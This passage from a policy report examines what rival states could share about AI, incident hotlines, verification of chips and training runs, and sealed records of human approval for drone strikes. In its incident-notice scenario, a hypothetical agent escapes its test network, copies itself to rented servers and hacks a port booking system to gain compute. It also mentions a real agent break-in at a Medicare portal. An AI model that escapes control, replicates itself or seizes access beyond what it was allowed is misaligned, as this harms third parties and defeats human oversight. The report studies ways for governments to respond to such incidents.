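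AI has most of the features that Coe and Vaynman say make the trade-off severe. A trained model is a file that a technician can copy in minutes, civilian and military versions may look the same, and the building that houses a model probably houses other secrets. Testing whether Belmark's system could disable Ardania's air defences would also require a realistic copy of those defences, so Ardania would be giving its rival the plans.

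Their theory of arms limits also applies to voluntary reports, since a rival can infer more from a report than its writer intended. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials recommend safety talks because the talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Officials in Beijing can see that as a reason to share less information in such talks.

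### Which safety topics rivals could work on

Bucknall and 21 colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, assessed four areas of technical safety work against four dangers of cooperation between rivals. Cooperation might push forward the most advanced AI everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage. They thought rivals could cooperate more easily on verification research and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure and evaluations, but they did not rule out the last two.

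Verification research develops tools for checking claims, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model, and these tools do not improve the AI itself. The main danger is that one side might hide a flaw in a tool that lets it fake compliance later, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. They point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew over one another's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so each knew in advance how much the others could see.

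Protocols set out what both sides already know, such as what counts as an AI incident, which details a report should contain, or how a developer should protect a model from theft. They reveal little, but states often use negotiations over them to promote rules that favour their own companies.

Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for safety research. A partner could use them to build more powerful AI, or could plant a backdoor in them. Software for running ordinary safety tests carries less of these risks than a shared computing centre.

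Evaluations measure what a model can do, and the risk of sharing one depends mostly on what it tests. A test of whether a model spreads falsehoods reveals little, but a test of its skill at cyberattacks may reveal national secrets, and it gives anyone trying to build such a model a score to improve. Testers also use tricks to draw out a model's best performance. Telling early language models to "think step by step" made them markedly better at many tasks, so a tester who shares a new trick of that kind may make a rival's models more capable.

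This assessment is based on careful reasoning, not measurement, and Bucknall and colleagues deliberately left out the benefits of cooperation. That omission is large because the safest topics to discuss tend to be the least reassuring. Ardania could agree with Belmark on a definition of "incident" and still not know whether Belmark can blind its radars. Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* has the same problem. It looked for common ground in more than 40 American and Chinese documents but set aside the most sensitive topics.

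### What a warning gives away

Even a report about danger can reveal progress. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Defenders learned that they had flaws to fix, and competitors learned that someone had built a model able to find them. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, uses this case to introduce a model of two laboratories, one of which can publish proof of a hazard while the other decides whether to speed up. (He notes that public records do not show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.)

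Suppose the rival will speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the sender is well advanced, and that 70% of hazards turn up in advanced laboratories. If everyone reported every hazard, the rival would speed up after each warning. But advanced laboratories have the most to lose if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. The rival knows this, so it treats each warning as weaker evidence that the sender is advanced and speeds up only some of the time. Warnings are therefore less risky than they first appear, but some of the most important hazards go unreported.

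Ding's most useful result is that a laboratory's warnings reduce the total risk if its only gain from warning others is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. This holds even though warnings sometimes provoke the rival, because the laboratory would keep quiet if the provocation outweighed the protection. If outsiders also reward the laboratory for warnings, it may publish some that do more harm than good.

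The same reasoning should roughly hold for governments. If Belmark tells Ardania about a runaway agent because both could suffer, the message is probably worth sending, but less so if Belmark mainly wants praise at a summit. One of Ding's remedies is poorly suited to two rival states. In his model, adding a confidential channel makes each public warning less likely to provoke the rival, but here the rival is the one receiving the confidential message.

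### What survives both objections

The race models give states a reason to withhold anything that shows how close the race is, and Coe and Vaynman's trade-off gives them a reason to withhold anything that would help a rival attack.

Rivals could share their military doctrine, and be safer for it, if they shared only the parts about how wars start and spread. Belmark could tell Ardania that it lets no program retaliate by itself without revealing how good its programs are. It should be more careful about sharing battlefield rules. If it announced that its drones never fire near ambulances, an enemy might park its launchers beside ambulances.

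Incident reports also pass if they are short. Ardania needs to know whose system is involved, what it has done, where it may go next and whether anyone has stopped it. It does not need the model's test scores or a description of the flaw that let it out. The reports will still reveal some information about progress, as in Ding's model, but mistaking an accident for an attack could be far worse. The American and Chinese governments seem to be starting with incident reports, through the channel they agreed on in September 2026. They also plan to exchange best practices for testing models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

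Rivals could share safety methods that do little to make AI more capable. Guest and Williams suggest methods for spotting when a system is behaving abnormally, discouraging it from seeking influence, and keeping several systems safe when they interact. They also suggest sharing tests for whether a model could evade human oversight. A government has a selfish reason to share these, since it may suffer if its rival loses control of an AI.

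Computing power is a borderline case. Large data centres are hard to hide, so a rival could already estimate most of what it would learn from a rough national total, though the total might rule out an enormous secret project. A rival could use precise figures for each site to see who is ahead and to choose targets.

Results of tests for dangerous capabilities are mostly unsuitable for sharing, although Ardania most wants to see them. A neutral laboratory could report only whether a model passes an agreed threshold, much as the missile sensor did. This would protect the details, but if both sides' models passed, each side would still learn that they were closely matched. Disclosure is most likely to help where the rival's fear is badly exaggerated, as with the Soviet missiles in 1961. In that case, Belmark would have to weigh the benefit of reassuring Ardania against the risk of looking weak.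 If states published only reassuring results, their silence would soon alarm their rivals.

Sharing training plans would more clearly fail to make rivals safer, because a rival that knows the date of the next leap knows how long it has to catch up or attack. Giving away the techniques themselves would fail too, but trading them for a promise of restraint might work. *The IAEA Solution* models such a bargain, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares some of its other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer if each side gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. But when the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap between the rivals falls within a certain range, and they would have to tell each other how far along they are to know whether it does.

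## Channels between rival governments and ways to check what they say

Rival governments that have decided what to tell each other also need a hotline that someone will answer and a reason to believe what they hear on it. Governments have run such hotlines since the 1960s, with mixed results.

### How earlier lines performed

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a letter in which Khrushchev offered terms took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in full. The American and Soviet governments then set up a hotline, which opened in August 1963. It carried typed messages, because leaders talking through interpreters might misunderstand each other or say something rash. Operators sent test messages around the clock so they would notice a fault before anyone needed the line.

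The hotline between Washington and Moscow had its first serious test in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, when President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, killing 34 people. American aircraft took off towards the war zone, where the Soviet fleet was bound to notice them. Johnson told Kosygin that "investigation is the sole purpose of this flight of aircraft" and asked him to inform the right people. Kosygin passed the message to Egypt. Johnson had explained a worrying movement before Moscow could misread it, and governments would need to use an AI incident channel in the same way.

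Leaders could still mislead each other over the hotline. When President Carter used it in December 1979 to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops, although those troops had just killed the head of that government.

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that they sometimes collided, and in May 1967 the American destroyer Walker hit Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of each other, refrain from aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and announce manoeuvres with agreed signals. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and delegations of officers met once a year to review them. In 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. The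 annual talks continued after the invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983.

The United States and China have had more trouble reaching each other in a crisis. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, but for hours he could not get anyone to take his calls. The two defence ministries had no dedicated telephone line until 2008. The line did not help in February 2023, when Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Beijing declined, saying that the United States had not created the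 right atmosphere.

Answering an emergency call can look like a political concession, and in Beijing an officer may need permission to speak from leaders who have not yet decided what to say. A scheduled meeting between naval officers avoids much of this. Attending it concedes nothing, the officers know each other, and they can settle a complaint about one captain before it reaches ministers.

The comparison is imperfect, though. The Soviet hotline also worked when leaders wanted it to, and Moscow still took calls during the war in Ukraine. In March 2023, a Russian fighter struck an American drone over the Black Sea, and the two defence ministers spoke the next day. Routine contact has not always worked with China either. The two militaries agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on maritime safety, but the talks did not prevent the Hainan collision, and Beijing suspended them in August 2022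 over a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives. China objects to American surveillance near its coast, and rules that made the flights safer might also make them more frequent. The Soviet navy, like the American one, operated far from home, so it had more to gain from common rules.

The record does support having a communication line that is used regularly. In 1988 Washington and Moscow opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices staffed day and night, to exchange the notices that their arms treaties required. They exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START treaty between 2011 and 2023. Most were routine, which was an advantage because a duty officer who has sent hundreds of them knows how to send an urgent one.

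### From warships to software

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The agreement would adapt the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement to cover uncrewed and autonomous military systems, whose behaviour a rival state may find hard to interpret.

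Adapting the 1972 rules takes some work because they assume a captain. An uncrewed boat may have nobody to read a signal or answer for its conduct at the annual meeting. States would have to convert the rules into limits that engineers can program, such as a minimum distance from foreign warships, and name an office responsible for each craft. They would also need a rule on seizure. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone near the Philippines while its mother ship was trying to recover it. China returned the drone five days later, and nobody had to decide whether seizing it was as serious as boarding a ship.

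Marking uncrewed craft with a light or radio beacon would let a nervous captain know that they have no crew, but also that he can ram them without killing anyone. A navy that expects harassment may therefore prefer to leave the other side unsure whether its craft are crewed. An agreement to mark them would probably still be worth having at sea and in the air, where the two sides meet every week. It would do little about an agent loose in a computer network, because such an agent has no physical position or flag.

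On 14 May 2024, American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The talks produced no joint statement, and the Biden administration never held a second round, although it made its pledge with China on nuclear weapons six months later.

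Unofficial dialogues have gone into more detail. In March 2024, scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on a list of red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. A breach of that line could almost serve as a trigger for an incident report. However, the scientists could not commit their governments to anything, and an academic dialogue has no one on duty to handle urgent reports.

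### The channel agreed in September 2026

AI returned to the official agenda through trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two countries' economic negotiators discussed it just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. According to the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), Bessent hoped the two sides could agree on the main risks, and he named runaway agents and non-state actors.

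After the visit both governments published short texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes one after the other. They match closely. Each announces a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The differences are small, but a lawyer would notice them:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | AI |
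| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its establishment |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (SI), yet the Chinese government kept writing "AI". Washington uses SI to mean AI in general, so the two channels should cover the same events. But a Chinese official who took the American term literally could conclude that a blackout caused by a crude program was not an "SI incident" and need not be reported. A one-line definition of the term would prevent this misunderstanding.

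The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that dialogue must not be allowed to "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Two days after the announcement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman backed the bilateral talks but called for the United Nations to remain the main channel (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*). This disagreement need not delay an incident line, which runs between two offices and does not depend on what happens at the United Nations.

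It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. A week later neither government had announced a date. On 24 November, after the leaders had met, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the next round as set for November. Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange, since Bessent described an understanding on military decisions afterwards. A delay would matter less than whether anyone has been working on the channel in the meantime.

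Almost everything that would make the channel work is still unspecified, at least in public:

- What triggers a call. The White House has not defined an incident. Stan reports that the Americans had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, which leaves each side to judge what threatens the other.
- Who answers. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public materials do not name any staff. It could be a treasury, a foreign ministry, an intelligence agency or a cyber security centre.
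- How fast. Bessent has spoken of swift notification, which could mean ten minutes or ten days.
- What the caller says. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained what kind of notice each side would give.
- What happens next. Neither government has promised to reply, to help, or to hold back a response while it waits for more information.

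Chinese commentators have noticed the same gaps. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists questions for the talks: what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and which information to share. It also includes the question of what should happen if a state fails to report, which American officials have not raised publicly. With so much agreement on the questions, a first draft should be possible. EconoTimes reports Christopher LaRoche's argument that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

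At the same summit, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's statement in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If a military drone fires by mistake, it may be unclear whether to call on the military line or the AI channel. Each can serve as a backup for the other, but the governments should settle which to use first. Otherwise each ministry may assume that the other has made the call.

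### A workable notice

Suppose a company in Belmark is testing an agent and tells it to finish a large computing job as cheaply as possible. At 02:10 the agent gets out of its test network and copies itself to three rented servers. To get more computing power, one copy breaks into the booking system of Sela, an Ardanian port where the navy refuels. It changes 14 berth bookings, and two warships can't dock. Ardania's admirals will soon wonder whether somebody is trying to keep their ships at sea without fuel.

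Belmark's first notice could look like this, with all times in UTC:

| Field | Belmark's entry | Why Ardania needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | BEL-14, version 1 | To match later updates to the same event |
| Sender | Duty officer, national AI incident desk | To call back, on a number already on file, and check that the notice is genuine |
| Type | Runaway agent; still active; inside Ardanian networks | To judge the urgency from a fixed code |
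| Times | Escaped 02:10; company noticed 04:50; government told 05:20; notice sent 05:50 | To compare with its own logs |
| Owner | Private company; no military or intelligence role | To rule out an attack, if true |
| Events | Three copies on rented servers; one changed 14 berths at Sela | To find the damage |
| How to recognise it | Addresses of the servers; the agent's identifier | To block it |
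| Action so far | Two copies stopped; the third still running | To know what danger remains |
| Permission | Ardania may isolate, copy or delete the agent | To act without seeming hostile |
| Request | Keep the logs; take no action against Belmark's networks before a call at 06:30 | To avoid making things worse |
| Confidence | 95% sure the agent is the company's; may be other copies | To know what Belmark doesn't know |
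| Next update | 07:50, even if nothing has changed | To avoid reading silence as deceit |

Ardania's duty officer should acknowledge the notice within 15 minutes, without having to ask a minister. This matters with a government like China's, where a request for comment would go to senior officials and might not be answered for hours. Both desks need the form in both languages, with fixed codes for type and urgency, so that nothing urgent depends on a translator.

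The notice leaves out how the agent escaped and how well it performs on tests.

Belmark could be lying, since it would give the same answer in the "owner" field if its navy had sent the agent. The permission field is harder to fake, because inviting Ardania to capture a copy and take it apart would mean handing over a military tool if the agent were one. The timing of the notice is also evidence, because an attacker normally wants surprise and has little reason to announce an operation before the victim detects it. A notice that arrives only after Ardania has complained is much weaker evidence.

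Sending a notice in time is harder than designing the form for it, because governments will run the channel but many incidents will start in companies. After documenting its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal, OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia. Even an excellent hotline between Washington and Canberra would not have helped during that time unless the US government already knew. Each state would therefore have to require its developers to report escapes to their own government, within about half an hour if the agent may have crossed a border. Belmark's company took 30 minutes to tell its government, which took another 30 to tell Ardania. That pace is demanding but realistic for people who have practised.

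Belmark's desk also needs to know when not to send an urgent notice. If it sent one for every agent that ignored an instruction, Ardania would stop reading them. A reasonable rule would require an urgent notice only when an AI system is acting outside its operator's control and has reached, or may soon reach, the other state's territory, networks or forces; when a military system fires or crosses a border without orders; or when an event at home could look like preparations for war on the rival's sensors. Everything milder could go into a weekly summary, which would also keep the line in regular use and the people at each end acquainted. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make the same point in the title of *Before the first AI crisis*, which calls for "a habit of talking".

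Other countries could get the telephone numbers they need from the UN's directory of cyber contacts. The directory has no agreed form for AI incidents, but the form above could be used by countries other than the two superpowers.

### Checking statements about AI development

Statements about AI development are harder to check than incident notices, which concern events that Ardania can partly see for itself. Suppose Belmark declares that it has 400,000 advanced AI chips at three sites, and that none of the chips is being used to train a model above an agreed size. Ardania would need different methods to check the number of chips, their locations and their use.

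**Declared data centres.** Large sites are easy to see because they need substations, cooling equipment and a lot of power. Since 2025, the research group Epoch AI has used satellite images and building permits to publish estimates for the biggest American ones. If each chip and its share of the cooling uses 2 kilowatts, Belmark's three sites should draw about 800 megawatts. But if the satellite estimate could be off by 15%, Belmark could hide 60,000 extra chips within that margin. The images also don't show what the chips are computing.

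**Chip records.** Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could in principle trace the chips from the factory. Suppose manufacturers supplied Belmark with 450,000 chips, and Belmark can prove that it scrapped 20,000. If it has declared only 400,000, then 30,000 are missing. Running those would take only about 60 megawatts, which the site of an old aluminium smelter could supply without attracting attention.

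The 30,000 missing chips may not be worth worrying about this year, but they could be later. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for two years, the missing chips could do work that takes 240,000 chips today. A limit based on computing power therefore loosens over time unless states keep lowering it.

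Real records are less complete than Belmark's. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. American suppliers' records also contain little information about chips that China makes itself.

**On-site inspection.** Inspectors can count racks, read serial numbers and compare power meter readings with the declaration. They can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If Belmark had replaced 1% of the declared chips with dummies and moved the real ones elsewhere, inspectors who examined 100 chips at random would have a 63% chance of finding at least one dummy. Examining 300 would raise that chance to 95%.

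Checking what the chips have been doing is more complicated. Under one proposal, the developer would save snapshots of a model at intervals during training and deposit a digital fingerprint of each. Inspectors would later pick a few intervals at random and rerun the training between those snapshots. If the recorded data and instructions turn one snapshot into the next, the record is probably genuine, and inspectors can add up how much computing the whole run needed. Chips do not always produce identical results, so inspectors must allow some error, and a developer could try to hide cheating within that margin. Because inspectors would also be handling the model itself, Belmark would insist that the rerun take place on a sealed computer that it had helped to inspect.

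Inspectors see only the sites they visit. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, at bases that both had listed. Similar inspections for AI would miss unlisted sites, which are the main worry.

**Secure hardware.** Some recent Nvidia chips can produce a signed statement of which software they are running, and at the end of 2025 the company said it had built optional software that estimates a chip's location. Ardania would learn much more from these features than from a photograph of a roof. But they were built to protect customers from hackers and dishonest data-centre operators, and here the suspected government owns the machine and can use a state's resources to tamper with it. In October 2025 academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which equipment costing under $1,000 let someone with physical access to a server extract its secret keys and forge such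 statements, and a government could surely do the same.

Engineers could instead attach separate devices to the cables between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas answering users' questions needs much less traffic between distant machines. A device that recorded or limited the traffic could distinguish the two without reading the contents. Both sides would have to trust the device, but not the chip's manufacturer.

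Whistleblowers could reveal secret sites that satellites miss. A treaty could require states to let employees report to an international office and to protect those who do. It is doubtful how well this would work in a closed country. After joining the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, the Soviet Union built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected it existed, but they learned its true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. An AI project with a few hundred well-paid engineers might stay secret for longer than an AI agreement would remain relevant.

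Intelligence from spies, intercepted messages and stolen documents can reveal hidden sites and, occasionally, what leaders intend. States already use these methods and need nobody's permission. But the findings are hard to show to anyone else and are sometimes wrong, as American estimates of Soviet missiles were.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite checks of declared sites | Large sites and their approximate power | Small sites; what the chips are doing | In use |
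| Chip records | Gaps between chips supplied and declared | Smuggled or secretly made chips | Suppliers have partial records; no shared register |
| On-site inspection | False counts; false training records | Sites not on the list | Counting is possible now; rerunning needs development |
| Secure hardware | What a chip is running, or where it is | Older chips; tampering by a state | Parts exist, but are not secure enough |
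| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and false records | Small or frightened workforces | Possible now where the law protects them |
| Intelligence | Hidden sites; sometimes intentions | Whatever the rival hides well | In use, but hard to share |

No single method of checking is good enough alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND report (Baker et al., 2025), argues that states could eventually rely on six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three that depend on people, including whistleblower programmes. The argument relies heavily on that independence. If the layers were fully independent and each had only a 30% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 88% of the time.

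However, the chip features and the attached devices only monitor chips that inspectors know about. If Belmark put its secret project at an undeclared site, it would escape all three, and the chance of detection would fall to about 66%. It might fall further, because a government that can hide a site can probably also frighten its workers into silence. The best use of money may therefore be tracing chips from the factory, which makes it harder to equip a hidden site.

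For the United States and China, a full declaration would also be embarrassing. An honest Chinese list of chips might include thousands imported in breach of American export controls, and Washington could use it to find the smugglers. The Americans would have to promise not to, which Congress would dislike. Secure hardware is difficult for a different reason. Beijing will not readily trust an American chip to verify its declarations, and Washington would be just as wary of one from Huawei. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a back door, at a time when American lawmakers were proposing to make exported chips report their location.

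Until both governments can trust a device that neither controls, they are limited to statements that the other can check from outside: where their large data centres are, roughly how much power they use, and when a new one will open. If Ardania's analysts then found a building the size of an airport on a satellite image, they would know it was the data centre that Belmark had announced in the spring. They still would not know whether Belmark's next model could blind Ardania's radars.

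## Whether states could check these rules and would keep them

Satellites can find a large data centre, but photographs cannot show whether a drone needs a person's approval before it fires. Suppose Ardania has promised that a named person will approve every strike, and Belmark's inspectors visit an Ardanian airbase to check. The inspectors could not tell by looking whether the drones were remotely piloted or autonomous, because that depends on their software.

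### Sealed records of human approval

Turning a supervised weapon into an autonomous one could be as simple as throwing a switch in its software, according to Gubrud and Altmann (*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, 2013), writing for a group of academics who want limits on military robots. Khachatryan notes that a software patch sent by email could turn a commercial drone into a strike aircraft. Armed forces would probably refuse to let foreigners read their control software. Altmann (*Verification Is Possible*, 2024) acknowledges that even if they agreed, they could upload a different version soon afterwards. Scharre and Lamberth (*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, 2022) also consider such inspections weak unless engineers find a way to monitor software continuously or build the limits into hardware.

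A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because inspectors can see bomb bays and missile mounts. But Altmann counts around 40 countries that already have armed drones and will not soon give them up. Scharre and Lamberth mention a narrower ban on small armed drones, regardless of their software. Cold War treaties likewise limited whole classes of missile, because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify. But few armies would give up small armed drones after the war in Ukraine.

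Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose checking the attack instead of the weapon. If an Ardanian major approved a strike on a radar, their scheme would work like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. It also records who the operator and the commander were, which they prove with physical keys.
2. A computer reduces the record to a digital fingerprint, or hash. A "glass box", so called because its design is public, stores the fingerprint and the time.
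3. The station sends the fingerprint to a second glass box on the drone, which logs the moment of firing. The order must have an earlier time than the shot.
4. An international body collects the fingerprints during inspections or over a secure line. Ardania keeps the records themselves.
5. If someone questions the strike, the body asks for the record, perhaps months later, when it no longer helps an enemy. If the record produces the same fingerprint, nobody has changed it since the strike.

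In his 2024 version, Altmann adds random checks and suggests signs that would justify a challenge, such as a reaction too fast for a person or a swarm that splits into more groups than its operators could plausibly control. The scheme would cost little, because armies already record their remote attacks.

A matching fingerprint proves that a record has not changed, but not that it was true when Ardania made it. Ardania could let the drone choose its target and have a program issue the approval a moment beforehand, with a generated video of a human operator's hands. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and they wrote before software could produce convincing video. Still, Ardania would have to fake a record for every illegal strike as it happened, because it could not know which strikes inspectors would later choose to check, and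 it would have to keep its drone crews quiet.

An easier way to cheat is to have a real operator approve whatever the software proposes. The record would then be genuine, but investigators could see from it, for instance, that the operator had looked at a map pin for two seconds. Outsiders have no such evidence about how people reviewed targets in Gaza or Iran, and getting it might be reason enough to adopt the scheme.

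Ardania could also use drones without glass boxes. Gubrud and Altmann propose that states register every remotely operated weapon, so wreckage without a box would be evidence of a breach if investigators could show which state the drone belonged to.

The easiest excuse for withholding a record is that a shell destroyed the control station, which will sometimes be true. The treaty could require a second copy elsewhere and penalise missing records above a small allowance, but if the allowance were 2%, Ardania could hide 20 illegal strikes in every 1,000. If jamming cuts a drone's link before it receives the fingerprint, an honest army will look guilty. Sending the fingerprint with the attack order would mostly solve this.

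Altmann accepts that the scheme needs development and testing, and that researchers have not yet systematically studied ways of cheating. The scheme also needs an international body, which a single objection in the CCW could block. He suggests that states could start without a treaty by depositing fingerprints with an intermediary they trust.

### When breaking a rule pays

Good records will not deter a state that would rather be caught than obey. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, argue that their checks, together with inspections and intelligence, should make the risks of cheating outweigh its uncertain military benefits. A state that weighs only these risks and benefits gains by breaking a rule if

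gain > chance of being caught × cost of being caught.

If the chance is 10%, the cost must be more than ten times the gain to deter cheating. If the chance is 50%, the cost need only be more than twice the gain. (This assumes that the cheat keeps the gain. If exposure also wipes it out, a cost of more than nine times the gain is enough at 10%.)

Penalties also have to grow with the number of violations, because a fixed penalty might deter a government from cheating once but not from cheating on a large scale. Suppose Ardania gains 1 from each unauthorised strike, inspectors examine a random 2% of strikes after the war, and Ardania loses 60 if they find any violations, however many. The expected loss from a single unauthorised strike is 1.2, which is more than the gain. A hundred unauthorised strikes would gain Ardania 100. Inspectors would have an 87% chance of examining at least one of them,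 so the expected loss would be only 52.

The condition gives different results for the three proposals:

| Rule | Gain from breaking it | Chance of being caught | Cost of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each strike | Faster attacks; drones that work despite jamming | Low without sealed records | Low in wartime, unless the enemy can respond in kind |
| The victim of a cyberattack waits before retaliating | Quick revenge; public approval | Near certain for an air strike, lower for a cyberattack | Lost allies; perhaps war with the wrong country |
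| The suspected state preserves its logs | Escape from blame, if guilty | Moderate | More suspicion, but no proof |
| A state reports dangerous AI incidents | No embarrassment | High if the rival has suffered damage, otherwise low | The rival stops believing its notices |
| A state reports its AI progress honestly | A hidden lead or a hidden weakness | Low | The rival assumes the worst |

The rule that states wait before an air strike is the easiest to check, because a state cannot bomb its neighbour in secret. Honest progress reports are the hardest to enforce, since a state may gain a great deal by lying and its rival will seldom find out.

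The chance of being caught under one rule often depends on the others. Suppose a sealed record would expose an unauthorised strike half the time, but investigators can establish whose drone it was in only 40% of cases. The overall chance of being caught is then 20%, so to deter the strike, the loss from exposure must be more than five times the gain, compared with twice the gain if attribution were certain. Better attribution would therefore make the authorisation rule easier to enforce. Authorisation records would also help attribution, much as sealed logs would help Belmark to show that its agent had blacked out Ardania's capital against orders.

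Penalties for breaking the authorisation rule can also discourage transparency. When Ardania reports that one of its drones has fired without approval, it admits to breaking the rule. If the penalty is heavy, it will be tempted to say nothing, and Belmark may then mistake an accident for an attack. States should therefore face a much lighter penalty if they report a violation within hours and hand over the record, even though some will describe deliberate strikes as accidents.

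### What happened to earlier rules

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Hindu bans on poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. They conclude that success depends partly on whether states want control after weighing a weapon's military value against the horror or instability it causes. It also depends on whether the rule is clear, whether forces can obey it, whether rivals can see that they do, and how many countries have to agree.

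Some of Scharre and Lamberth's judgments now look generous. They class the 1997 mine ban as generally successful, but five European countries have since left it. Their list is still useful because it separates bans on weapons from rules about how to use them. Only three entries concern treaties that regulate a weapon's use without banning it, as a rule requiring human authorisation would. Scharre and Lamberth judge that the rules on submarines and mines failed and that the one on incendiary weapons had mixed success.

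The collapse of the submarine rules is the closest parallel. Before the First World War, the rules allowed a warship to sink an enemy warship without warning, but it had to stop a merchant ship, search it, and get the crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine could hardly do this, because it had no room for another crew, and on the surface it lost its only advantage and became easy to ram or shoot.

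German submarines mostly obeyed at first. But Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913. It assured the United States that the ships would fire only if fired upon, but told their captains to shoot at any submarine that was clearly pursuing them with hostile intent. In November 1914 Britain declared the North Sea a military area, in effect blockading Germany. In February 1915 Germany answered by declaring that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. That May a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. American protests led Germany to limit its attacks for a time, but in January 1917 it returned to unrestricted attacks, hoping to break the stalemate. The United States declared war in April.

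Everyone could see Germany's sinkings, so verification was not the problem. Germany judged the gain to be worth it even though the consequences included war with the United States. A state may break a rule if it thinks doing so will win the war, however good the inspectors are.

At the Washington conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed banning submarines, but France and others objected. Treaties in 1930 and 1936 instead restated the rules on submarine warfare that had already failed. On 3 September 1939 Hitler ordered German submarines to follow them. Within weeks Germany began making exceptions, partly because merchant ships were reporting submarines' positions by radio. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

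A submarine surfacing to warn a merchant ship is like a weapon waiting for approval over a radio link. Both are exposed when they most need protection, and the enemy can exploit the rule by arming merchant ships or jamming the link. Armies are more likely to keep a rule that lets a person choose the target before launch. The comparison is too pessimistic about compliance in one respect, because a submarine captain who obeyed risked his own life and his crew's, while an army that obeys the authorisation rule will often lose only a cheap drone.

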